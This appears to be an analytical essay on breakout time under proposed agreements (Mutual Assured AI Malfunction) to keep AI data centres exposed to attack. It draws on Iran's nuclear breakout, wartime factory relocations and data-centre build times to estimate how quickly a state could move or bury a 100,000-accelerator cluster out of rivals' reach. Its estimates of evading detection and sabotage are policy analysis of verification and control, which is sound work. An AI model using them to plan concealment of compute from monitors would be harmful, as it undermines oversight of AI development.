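# Breakout time from agreements to keep AI compute exposed

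## Agreements to keep AI sites exposed, and what breakout time measures

An exposure agreement is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Rival states, in practice the United States and China, would promise to keep their major AI sites known, above ground and open to attack, so that neither could safely pursue dominance through AI. Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to break that promise until it has put enough AI capacity out of its rivals' reach to matter. If the rivals don't notice within that time, they can no longer act, and they have kept their own sites exposed for nothing. No exposure agreement exists, so every figure for breakout time is an estimate, and most estimates rely on comparable cases such as nuclear programmes or wartime factory moves.

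The promise would cover compute, the physical equipment that AI models run on. Compute consists of accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models, and the power, cooling and fast networks they need to work. The best-known accelerator is the H100, made by the American firm Nvidia. Companies install accelerators by the tens of thousands in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts nearby buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart. Because chips differ in performance, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. The world total passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,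 Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model does its task well. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, occupies very large clusters of accelerators for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough accelerators can run the model. A state that wants to protect its AI programme therefore has to protect both the machines, which are heavy and conspicuous, and the weights, which can be copied like any other data. An exposure agreement mainly affects the machines.

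### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might invent weapons faster than anyone could answer them. It might even cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everybody. Either outcome threatens the survival of the other powers, which gives those powers strong reason to disable the project before it finishes.

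On this account, they also have the means, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs its own successors with little human involvement.

Their example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run. The ladder then moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but the upper part of the ladder depends on missiles being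 able to reach the buildings, and they point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default situation, which states only have to recognise, so it needs no treaty to establish it. They propose an agreement to keep AI sites exposed as a way to preserve it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side's defences against incoming missiles, because a state with a good enough shield might believe it could strike first and survive the reply. A fortified data centre would weaken MAIM in roughly the way a missile shield would have weakened nuclear deterrence. The proposal therefore includes "formal understandings" not to fortify data centres. It also includes inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services,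 and would place large data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would not kill a city's population.

The authors believe that hardening a frontier data centre, for example by burying it, is ruinously expensive and several times slower than an ordinary build. If that makes hardening impractical, a promise not to do it is easy to make but adds little. The promise, and the number of months a state would need to break it, matter more if hardening is feasible despite the expense and delay. The authors answer that rumours alone could frighten a rival into acting, so an understanding has value even when nobody is hardening a site. That seems right, but an understanding calms fears only if each side thinks it would catch a breach in time.

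Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, rely on detection more openly. Replying to critics of MAIM, they say that a rival who hardens its sites in defiance of demands for transparency would give other states ample confirmation of hostile intent, and that those states could then justifiably consider stronger measures. The confirmation has to arrive while stronger measures would still work. Hendrycks and Khoja also present MAIM as an arrangement for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification, so an exposure agreement would not have to last forever to serve its supporters' purpose.

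*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions a similar rule, an international ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines, among the agreements worth studying. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours a quite different policy, an international halt to frontier AI. They doubt that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable, and they want such a regime to lead to a halt.

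Governments have not adopted any agreement to keep AI sites exposed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that Presidents Trump and Xi finished their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, said would meet by November. After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*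 (2026). Talks and hotlines could lead to an exposure agreement, but none of these steps obliges either country to leave a data centre unfortified.

### Where the idea of breakout time comes from

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The common benchmark for that amount is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains. The estimate depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how well they work, how much enriched uranium it already holds, and how far it has enriched that uranium. The last factor matters a lot because natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that a bomb needs, and enriching it to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the effort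 needed to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons.

In 2013 Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges and held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, and analysts put its breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal cut enrichment to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, which together lengthened breakout time to about a year. The Obama White House made its public case for the deal in terms of breakout time. *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* compared the old two to three months with a new figure of 12 months or more.

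That year was meant to give other governments enough time to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. An American official also described breakout time as a useful way to quantify negotiating goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Negotiators can choose how much warning they want, then calculate how many centrifuges to allow. Designers of an exposure agreement could try the same thing with terms on siting and construction, if they knew how each term affected breakout time.

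The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week". American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites the following month. The Congressional Research Service describes the deal as effectively no longer in force.

Even while the one-year figure held, it measured less than many people assumed. It covered only declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It also excluded the other steps needed to build a weapon. American intelligence estimated in 2015 that these would take about a year, though Iran could do them while it enriched uranium, and the Arms Control Association adds that they would be easier to hide. The figure didn't measure Iran's intentions either. By mid-2020 breakout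 time had shrunk to between three and six months, yet American officials saw no decision to build a bomb.

Barnett and Scher extended the term to AI, defining breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities. Their 2025 agenda lists "compute breakout time" among its open research questions. They ask how long a state would take to build covert data centres, given its existing data centres and any controls on its chips, and how soon China or North Korea could make an H100-class chip from different starting points. They write that the question about covert data centres matters a great deal where states depend on sabotage to restrain one another, because such states need a clear view of each other's infrastructure.

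The AI case favours the defector more than the Iranian one did. Iran had to make its fissile material, whereas the parties to an exposure agreement would already own their accelerators lawfully, and the basic promise doesn't limit how many they can have. This is like allowing a country a full stock of weapons-grade uranium as long as it keeps the stock in an open field. For a country that already has a million accelerators, breakout time should therefore measure how long it takes to move and protect them, or to divert new ones before they reach a known site, rather than how long it takes to make chips from scratch.

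### The timing test and its two finish lines

Barnett and Scher state the condition for stability: rivals must detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any one country can break out. As an inequality, it reads:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of a violation until a rival is confident that it is happening. Response time runs from that finding until the rival's countermeasure takes effect, so it includes the government's internal debate as well as the attack. If, for illustration, breakout takes twelve months and a response takes three, the rival has nine months to detect the violation. Even a correct finding in month ten would be too late, because the response would take effect after breakout.

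The calculation assumes that the violation starts on the day of the decision. A state may instead spend months on preparations that break no rule. Those months count towards its breakout time, but its rivals learn nothing from them. The time rivals need to notice and act should then be compared only with the part of the breakout that remains after the first violation. If our imaginary state spends the first five of its twelve months on lawful preparations, its rivals have seven months to notice and act.

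Each side also has to believe that the inequality holds. A government that wrongly thinks its rivals are slow may try to break out and provoke the attack the agreement was meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher see two ways to make such an agreement more likely to hold. States can make themselves easier to observe, as parties to the Open Skies Treaty did by permitting reconnaissance flights, or they can lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its parties to scrap warships.

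Any of these times can change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause in AI development, such as the one the AI Futures Project has proposed for the 2030s, and uses "response window" for the time a country has to act on a secret advance. In its illustrative example, a follower six months behind at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Two years into the pause, it needs 5.74 months, because installed compute has kept growing while both sides obeyed the rules. These figures come from a scenario and are weak evidence about any real country. The mechanism is plausible, though, so a margin that looks comfortable when an agreement is signed can disappear even if both sides comply.

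Gan measures breakout time until the cheater reaches a level of capability. For an exposure agreement, it could instead be measured until the cheater achieves protection, meaning that enough of its compute is beyond attack. This gives a shorter breakout time, because protection comes before capability. A state that has just sealed its accelerators inside a mountain has protected them, but it may still need months of training to produce something decisive, such as an AI system that gives it a lasting military advantage, and the training may fail.

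The agreement can still fail at the protection line. Its purpose is to preserve rivals' ability to threaten to destroy or disable the machines. Once enough machines are out of reach, the rivals may know exactly what is going on inside and be unable to stop it by that means. Suppose a state needs eighteen months to protect its compute and another twelve to train a decisive model, and its rivals become certain of what it is doing in month twenty. The model is still ten months away, but the rivals are two months too late to stop it by destroying or disabling the compute.

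Hendrycks and colleagues would object that a buried site is never wholly safe, because builders can sabotage it during construction, insiders and hackers can reach it afterwards, and rival governments can threaten other things the state cares about. These are fair points, and they make "beyond attack" a matter of degree. But they support deterrence in general more than they support the exposure agreement. Threatening ports or power grids means threatening a wider war, which a government could do without any agreement, and infiltration is less reliable than a missile strike on an exposed site at a known location.

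How much the gap between the two lines matters depends on how fast AI can improve once it does its own research. The analyst David Abecassis has argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, the contest is nearly over once the sites are protected. If the recursion is slower, rivals who miss the protection deadline still have time to apply pressure or run a crash programme of their own.

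The drawback of using the earlier deadline is that rivals would have to act against a building site or a convoy of chips, before anyone has trained anything dangerous and while innocent explanations are still credible. The Arms Control Association saw a similar danger in the debate over Iran, where people who treat breakout as the last moment for intervention can end up using it to justify a military strike. A short breakout time therefore endangers an exposure agreement both by letting a cheater finish before rivals can respond and by pushing nervous rivals to attack early.

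### A reference cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents

How long it takes to move, bury or power "enough compute" depends on how much is enough. Here, "the reference cluster" means 100,000 H100-equivalents together with their servers, networks and cooling. Epoch AI records a cluster of that size, Colossus 1, as the largest in the world in September 2024, so a cluster this large could once support frontier training.

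Its demand for electricity follows from one multiplication:

power = number of accelerators × watts per accelerator, including its share of the server × cooling overhead

The middle term has to include the server because an accelerator shares its box with processors, memory, fans and network cards that also draw current. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts on the basis of Nvidia's data sheet for its eight-accelerator server, which works out at 1,300 watts each. That figure appears to leave out the cooling plant and the losses in power equipment. An overhead of 10 to 25 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a modern site:

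100,000 × 1,300 W × 1.10 = 143 MW

100,000 × 1,300 W × 1.25 = 163 MW

Running 100,000 H100s would take roughly 140 to 165 megawatts. As a rough check, *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, lists two clusters of 10,000 H100s at 15 megawatts each, which scales to 150 megawatts for 100,000.

By late 2026 the reference cluster is no longer large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre as the biggest operating site, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. Those figures cover the computing equipment without its cooling, and the comparable figure for the reference cluster is 130 megawatts. New Carlisle draws about eight times as much, and Abilene a little over six. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts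 on average, five or six times what the reference cluster needs with cooling included.

The gap is wider in computing power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, fourteen times the size of the reference cluster. The figure of 140 to 165 megawatts for that cluster therefore applies only to H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in chip performance per watt at roughly 1.6 times a year. At that rate, chips two years newer would supply the same 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 51 megawatts before cooling, and a state with access to them would have much less to power and to hide.

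The reference cluster is a unit of measurement, so a state that put one out of reach would not necessarily have broken out. It would have protected less than one per cent of the world's AI compute as of January 2026, or about as much as the largest site contained in September 2024. That could be enough if rivals had paused, or if the state needed only to run and improve a model it had already trained, but it might matter little if rivals went on training at full scale in the open.

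## How fast factories were moved and buried, 1941–1945

There is no public record of a state moving or burying a large cluster of accelerators under threat of attack. The nearest evidence comes from the Second World War, when the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan each tried to put arms factories beyond an enemy's reach. Such a move involves three periods that are easily confused: how long until the machines reach a safer site, how long until they produce anything there, and how long until they return to full output. The first matters for how soon a state breaking an exposure agreement could protect its compute, and the other two for how soon it could use that compute again.

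### The Soviet evacuation

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and its armies soon threatened the southern and western regions where many of the Soviet Union's arms plants stood. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1992), in *Barbarossa*, writes that Soviet leaders had discussed moving capacity inland before the war but did nothing, because expanding existing plants was cheaper and it had become treasonous to suggest that an invader might get that far. He calls the evacuation "inspired improvisation". *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that earlier contingency plans named factories to move and places to receive them, so officials may have had something to work from. But nobody had planned for a retreat on the scale of 1941.

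Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* counts 1,523 large enterprises with a role in defence production among those moved in 1941 and 1942. The first wave ran from late June to the end of December 1941, and a second followed in the summer and autumn of 1942. The number of railway wagons is much less certain. The hobby site Historical Boys' Clothing gives 300,000, while SimpleStudy's *Soviet War Economy (AQA A-Level History)*, a set of school revision notes, gives about 20,000 trains. Together they imply 15 wagons per train, too few to be plausible for heavy freight, so at least one figure is probably wrong or counts something different. Several hundred thousand wagonloads is a fair guess at the minimum.

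A Soviet evacuation council chose which plants would go to which cities and allotted them trains. According to The History of the Twentieth Century's *All For the Front* (2026), the government began planning in mid-August 1941 to move whole factories with their workers. It also reports that some communities learned of the German approach only when shells began to land. Crews took machines apart, loaded them with half-finished parts and drawings, and destroyed what they had to leave. Troop trains had priority, so factory trains sometimes waited on sidings for many days. At the new sites, workers bolted down machines before there were walls around them. The southern Urals alone took in 329 enterprises or parts of enterprises, many of which merged into existing factories.

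The effect of moving factories on output is hard to separate from the other effects of the invasion. *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (Harrison 1994) shows that munitions production in the third quarter of 1941 was two to three times its first-quarter level, because plants had spare capacity and people worked longer hours. Industrial output began to fall in September. By the end of the year it was half the pre-war level, and production of cable and ball bearings had almost stopped. This was partly because factories were in transit, but the invasion had also cut supplies of power and metal to the factories that had not moved. War production began to rise again in 1942.

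Plant No. 183 in Kharkov, in eastern Ukraine, was the largest producer of the T-34 medium tank. Its evacuation began in September 1941, and it started setting up in the Urals in December and January, according to Tank Archives' *Table of arrivals of tanks at the front lines in 1941* (2022). Its destination was Uralvagonzavod, a railway-wagon works in Nizhny Tagil. The works was well suited to the move because it already had large assembly shops, its own metallurgy and its own energy plant (www1.ru, 2026). Eleven evacuated enterprises ended up at the site, according to Мемориал Победа 79's *Tagilskie tanki (Uralskiy vagonostroitelnyy zavod)*.

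Moscow expected tanks almost at once. An order of 27 December 1941, translated in Tank Archives' *Order of the People's Commissariat of Defense #80-Mss* (2019), required the plant to build 430 T-34s in January, with daily output rising from ten to eighteen over the month. According to Military Review's *T-34*, the plant missed its plan for the first three months of 1942, and deliveries jumped only in May. Since deliveries trail production, production probably recovered a little earlier.

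By then the plant had changed both the tank and how it was made. Engineers had simplified 770 parts and eliminated another 5,641, and machining a hull took 80 standard hours instead of 260. Redesign therefore contributed a lot to the later growth, which brought the relocated plant's total to about 15,000 tanks of the T-34's first main version, according to History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production*. A plant that had only rebuilt its former production line might have taken longer to recover.

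### Germany scatters its aircraft industry

Germany had more warning but made less use of it. The main account is the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The Survey inspected bombed plants and questioned captured officials after the war. Many of the report's dates and costs come from managers with reputations to protect, and the investigators complained of constant "buck passing". According to the report, in 1942 the German Air Ministry finished a study of how to disperse the aircraft industry, but the High Command disliked such a defensive measure and industrialists thought it wasteful. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, after American bombers with fighter escorts had struck plants deep inside Germany for several days in a row.

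After that the industry moved quickly. Karl Otto Saur, who ran the emergency programme, planned to break 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and about 300 of these existed by the end of the war. Between April and August 1944, engine makers spread 51 plants across 249 locations. Firms took over textile mills and tram sheds. Many first ran extra shifts to stockpile parts, so that assembly could continue while the machines were being moved. The authorities ordered workers to follow their machines.

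Aircraft output rose during the dispersal, from an average of 2,172 a month in the second half of 1943 to 2,811 in the first half of 1944. The Bombing Survey attributes the rise to materials that managers had ordered for a large expansion in the autumn of 1943, which were now reaching the assembly lines as parts. The industry also had about twice the plant it needed, because most factories worked a single shift before 1944. The rise is therefore weak evidence that dispersal does not reduce output.

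Between July 1943 and December 1944, Germany built 53,000 aircraft, which the investigators estimated was about 18,000 fewer than planned. They attributed roughly half of the shortfall to bomb damage and half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. Dispersal therefore reduced output by about 9,000 aircraft, or an eighth of planned production. This estimate assumes that the industry could have met its plans, which is generous. The investigators also thought that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had left the industry where it was.

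Some firms did much worse than average. In March 1944, BMW decided to move aircraft-engine production from Munich into a railway tunnel in Alsace. It began moving in June and finished in September, as the Allied armies approached. It then had to move everything back to sites around Munich, which took until November. BMW lost more engines to the move than to earlier bombing.

Dispersal made the factories hard to find. Allied intelligence predicted German output of 22,440 aircraft for 1944, and actual output was 39,807. But a fighter whose wings, fuselage and engine came from different towns needed working railways, which were easy to find. As Allied bombing wrecked the transport system in the autumn and winter of 1944, parts stopped arriving and production collapsed, although many of the small plants were undamaged. By then German planners were trying to concentrate production again, this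 time underground or inside concrete bunkers.

### The Mittelwerk tunnels

The best-known underground factory of the war assembled the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. On the night of 17 August 1943, British bombers attacked the German army's rocket centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020), the armaments minister Albert Speer and other officials chose a new site nine days later, inside the Kohnstein, a hill near Nordhausen in central Germany. The SS brought the first 107 prisoners there from the Buchenwald concentration camp on 28 August.

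They could start so soon because most of the tunnels already existed. Excavation had begun in 1936, and the state had been using the space as a fuel store. Two main tunnels, each about 1.7 kilometres long, ran through the hill with more than forty cross-tunnels between them, although one still had to break through to the far side. The Bombing Survey says that the conversion needed only minor changes, but more than 10,000 prisoners dug for over six months, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor*, and most lived underground next to the blasting, with little water and hardly any sanitation. Registered deaths rose from five in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*. By early April the toll was nearly 6,000, including the dying prisoners whom the SS had sent to other camps.

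The museum dates the first V-2 assembly to late December 1943, and the Bombing Survey dates it to February 1944. The plant's director, Georg Rickhey, estimated that it made 20 missiles in January 1944, 300 in May and 250 a month over the summer. From September the plant made 600 to 700 a month, short of its target of 900. The move explains only part of the delay, because the missile itself wasn't ready. Early in 1944 about four-fifths of the missiles fired broke up in the air, and in June Hitler ordered production cut until engineers fixed the fault.

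The Mittelwerk also makes underground projects look more successful than they usually were, because it was one of the few to produce much. The Holocaust Museum describes many of the others as grotesquely unrealistic. In March 1945 the camp system around Nordhausen held about 40,000 prisoners, of whom only a small minority made weapons. Most of the rest were digging tunnels and building roads and railways for projects that yielded very little. More than 20,000 people died in the system, including the victims of the death marches at the end of the war.

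Figures from the aircraft maker Messerschmitt, reproduced in the Bombing Survey, suggest what underground building cost at a less convenient site. The company built a wooden factory in a forest at Gauting in two months, as planned, for 700,000 reichsmarks. Its underground plant at Kematen was due to take eight months and was still unfinished after ten, at a cost of about 4.1 million. Per square metre of working space, Kematen cost eight times as much as Gauting based on its planned area, and thirteen times as much based on the area finished. The forest factories also turned out to be fairly safe, since Allied intelligence never found the exact location of any of them. But they relied entirely on staying hidden, whereas the Mittelwerk could probably have withstood an attack by an enemy who knew where it was.

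Underground factories still depended on services from outside. The Mittelwerk drew its electricity from stations about 16 kilometres away, and the investigators thought that bombing them would have stopped production for a while. In the spring of 1944, Daimler-Benz was ordered to move engine-part production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg. The mine shared the local community's power supply, which failed whenever bombs hit nearby power stations. Damp air damaged the machine tools, and a goods lift up to the entrance was not ready until early 1945. In March 1945 a raid on a nearby railway bridge cut the plant's power cables, water and access road, though the tunnels suffered no serious damage. The managers concluded that such a plant was "a hopeless undertaking" without its own power, water and underground transport.

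### Japan starts too late

Japan began moving its factories after the attacker had gained the advantage. The military's own aircraft depots moved first. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the army began shifting engine work from Tachikawa, near Tokyo, in August 1944, before any raids in the area. A naval depot at Omura started in October, after an attack. Another at Hiro had drawn up elaborate plans a year in advance but did not start moving until January 1945. Private manufacturers generally started even later.

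Earlier raids had prompted the dispersal of Mitsubishi's engine works in Nagoya, which slowed production to 129 engines in March 1945. A raid on 7 April still destroyed most of the plant, and it completed only 15 engines that month.

### Months to safety and months to output

The three moves below have the clearest dates. Times are in months from the decision to move, except for Plant No. 183, where they are from the start of the evacuation.

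| Move | Machines at the new site | First output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant No. 183 to Nizhny Tagil, from September 1941 | 3–4 months | ordered for month 4 | about 8 months |
| V-2 assembly to the Mittelwerk, from August 1943 | installation began within about a month | 4–6 months | about 12 months |
| BMW engines to Alsace, from March 1944 | 6 months | none | none |

In the two successful moves, the factory was out of its enemy's reach months before it produced much, so an enemy that waited for signs of output would have acted too late. Both factories moved to sites that were largely ready, one with workshops and an energy plant and the other with tunnels. The moves are therefore weak evidence of how long a state would need if it first had to find a power supply or dig tunnels.

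Accelerators are lighter than machine tools and worth far more per tonne, so transport should be quicker than in 1941 and take up less of the total time, and a state could justify spending much more to protect each load. The destination should be harder to prepare, however, because accelerators need far more power and cooling. A lathe can stand idle through a power cut and start again, and a wartime engine plant could run, badly, on a town's spare electricity. The reference cluster needs 140 to 165 megawatts, and its operators have to remove almost all of that energy as heat.

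Accelerators are probably also easier to destroy than machine tools. By September 1944 bombing had wrecked only about 5 per cent of the machine tools in the German aircraft-engine industry, and crews often dug the rest out of the rubble and put them back to work. The Bombing Survey noted that electrical equipment suffered most. German firms could wait for the first raid and still have machine tools to move. The owner of a bombed data centre might have very little left, and so would have to start moving accelerators before any attack, which would itself violate the agreement.

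Wartime governments could also impose hardships that are hard to imagine in peacetime. Saur's staff put aircraft workers on a 72-hour week and threatened to send plant managers to Dachau, and the Mittelwerk depended on slave labour. In *Industry and the Economy*, Harrison (2008) calls the Soviet relocation immensely costly and estimates that at least 2,000 civilians a day were dying prematurely in 1942, when the state was putting nearly everything it had into the war. A modern government might not match those schedules by ordinary means, although it would have better machinery and could offer contractors a great deal of money.

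The war also affected how quickly factories could be moved. These states were already fighting, so an enemy who noticed a factory being moved could bomb it but could not respond by starting a war. A state leaving an exposure agreement would have to worry that discovery could lead to war, and its precautions would slow the move. But it would not have to move machines under shellfire or leave them on a siding while troop trains passed. It could also prepare the destination in peacetime, which Soviet and German officials had mostly failed to do before the bombing began.

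## Moving accelerators to new sites and modular data centres

The simplest way to break an exposure agreement is to take accelerators out of a known data centre and reinstall them where rivals can't find or can't hit them. Most of the evidence on how long that takes comes from companies that build new data centres, because fitting out a hall is much the same job whether the racks come from a factory or from another site. Transport takes days or weeks, but preparing a building with enough power and cooling takes months or years unless it was done in advance.

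### From shutdown to restart

To move a cluster, operators first save a checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) and shut the cluster down in blocks. Technicians then disconnect the power and network cables and drain the coolant from any liquid-cooled equipment. They can wheel out whole racks (the steel cabinets that hold the servers) or remove the servers and pack them separately. Whole racks are quicker to reinstall but easier to damage on a bad road.

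At the new site, crews fix the racks in place, connect them to power, fill the cooling loops and check for leaks. They also have to rebuild the network, which accelerators use constantly to exchange data during training. Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 accelerators that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024, connects them through three tiers of switches (NVIDIA, 2024). If every accelerator has its own link and each tier has as many links as the one below, Colossus has about 300,000 links. A cluster with a poor network may still run, but slowly. NVIDIA, which sells the equipment and so isn't neutral, puts data throughput at 95 per cent on Colossus and 60 per cent on standard Ethernet at that scale.

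Last, technicians test the hardware by running single servers at full load, then larger groups, and replace any parts that broke during the move. They then load the checkpoint and resume training.

Most of these steps can overlap. Lorries can leave while crews are still unplugging other racks, and the first hall can start work before the last racks arrive. But nobody can test a rack at full load until the building has power and cooling, so the total time depends on that work. A state can do it while the accelerators are still running at the old site, and moving them before it is finished would leave them idle. Commercial builders already work in this order. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that the chips, the most expensive part of a data centre, usually arrive at the end of construction.

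### The reference cluster on the road

Operators rarely publish the weight of a cluster or the labour needed to move one, so the round numbers here are illustrative. At eight accelerators per server, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers. Nvidia's eight-accelerator H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so the servers alone weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes. At four servers per air-cooled rack, they fill 3,125 racks, each assumed to weigh 800 kg once loaded and packed. Network and storage equipment might add a fifth. A lorry could carry about 20 of these racks.

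Newer equipment fits much more computing into each rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 accelerators in one liquid-cooled rack that weighs about 1.5 tonnes when packed, so a lorry could carry perhaps 12. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts about 110,000 of these accelerators as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each, so 550 racks would match the reference cluster. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, was already running at four cloud companies in July 2026. Matching the cluster with that system should take even fewer racks.

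| | H100, air-cooled | GB200, liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | about 39,600 |
| Racks, with network and storage | 3,750 | 660 |
| Mass | 3,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Lorry loads | about 190 | 55 |
| Days of transport at 10 loads a day | 19 | 6 |

Ten loads a day would need only 20 lorries if each delivered one load every two days. If an air-cooled rack takes 10 hours of labour to disconnect and pack, and another 30 to install, cable and check, then 200 people at the old site and 600 at the new one could keep pace with the lorries by working ten-hour shifts. Even if a liquid-cooled rack took twice the labour, the same crews would finish in about a week.

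Those installation times are probably optimistic. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first 25,000 H100-equivalents at that site to 11 August 2024 and the full 100,000 to 2 September. At that rate, about 3,400 accelerators a day, the whole reference cluster would take 29 days to install. NVIDIA reports 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training, but doesn't say how many accelerators were in use by then. With a few more weeks for tests and repairs, a determined state might get an H100 cluster from shutdown to full operation in five to eight weeks, provided the new building was ready.

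Builders normally allow longer. To estimate when sites will open, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, which covers interior work, racks and networking. It allowed three months to install the servers in one Chinese building whose structure was complete.

A state could also store the accelerators in ordinary warehouses until a new site was ready. On the figures above, emptying the known site would take about three weeks, or one week with newer racks. The accelerators would then be safe for as long as rivals couldn't find them, but they would sit idle until the new site was ready. A state might accept that if it feared an imminent attack. It makes less sense for a state that hopes to pull ahead, since its rivals' clusters would still be running.

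### How long powered and cooled space takes

American builders are among the fastest, and they usually need more than a year to bring an AI data centre into operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues took 20 American AI data centres from Epoch AI's records, most of them far larger than 100 megawatts, and measured the time from announcement or land clearing to actual or expected first operation. The average was 13 months for sites that relied mainly on their own generators and 25 months for sites that relied on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months for future projects, partly because the grid queue is growing and partly because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. Averaged over both kinds of power, their estimates range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with the United States at 24. All these estimates exclude early planning and land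 permits, and they assume that a 100-megawatt site needs another year after first operation to reach full power.

Individual projects vary more than these averages suggest. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's records, the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running after 13 months, about the power the reference cluster needs.

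The best-documented Chinese case is slower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that builders began clearing land at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. The first building, with 42 megawatts for computing equipment, was running 20 months later. By August 2026, after 34 months, the site had 170 megawatts but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, because Huawei's chips need more power for the same computation. Epoch AI expects it to pass 100,000 in December 2026, more than three years after work began. Huawei built the site in stages, so a Chinese government that prioritised speed could probably build faster, but it would still have to supply more power per unit of compute than an American government would.

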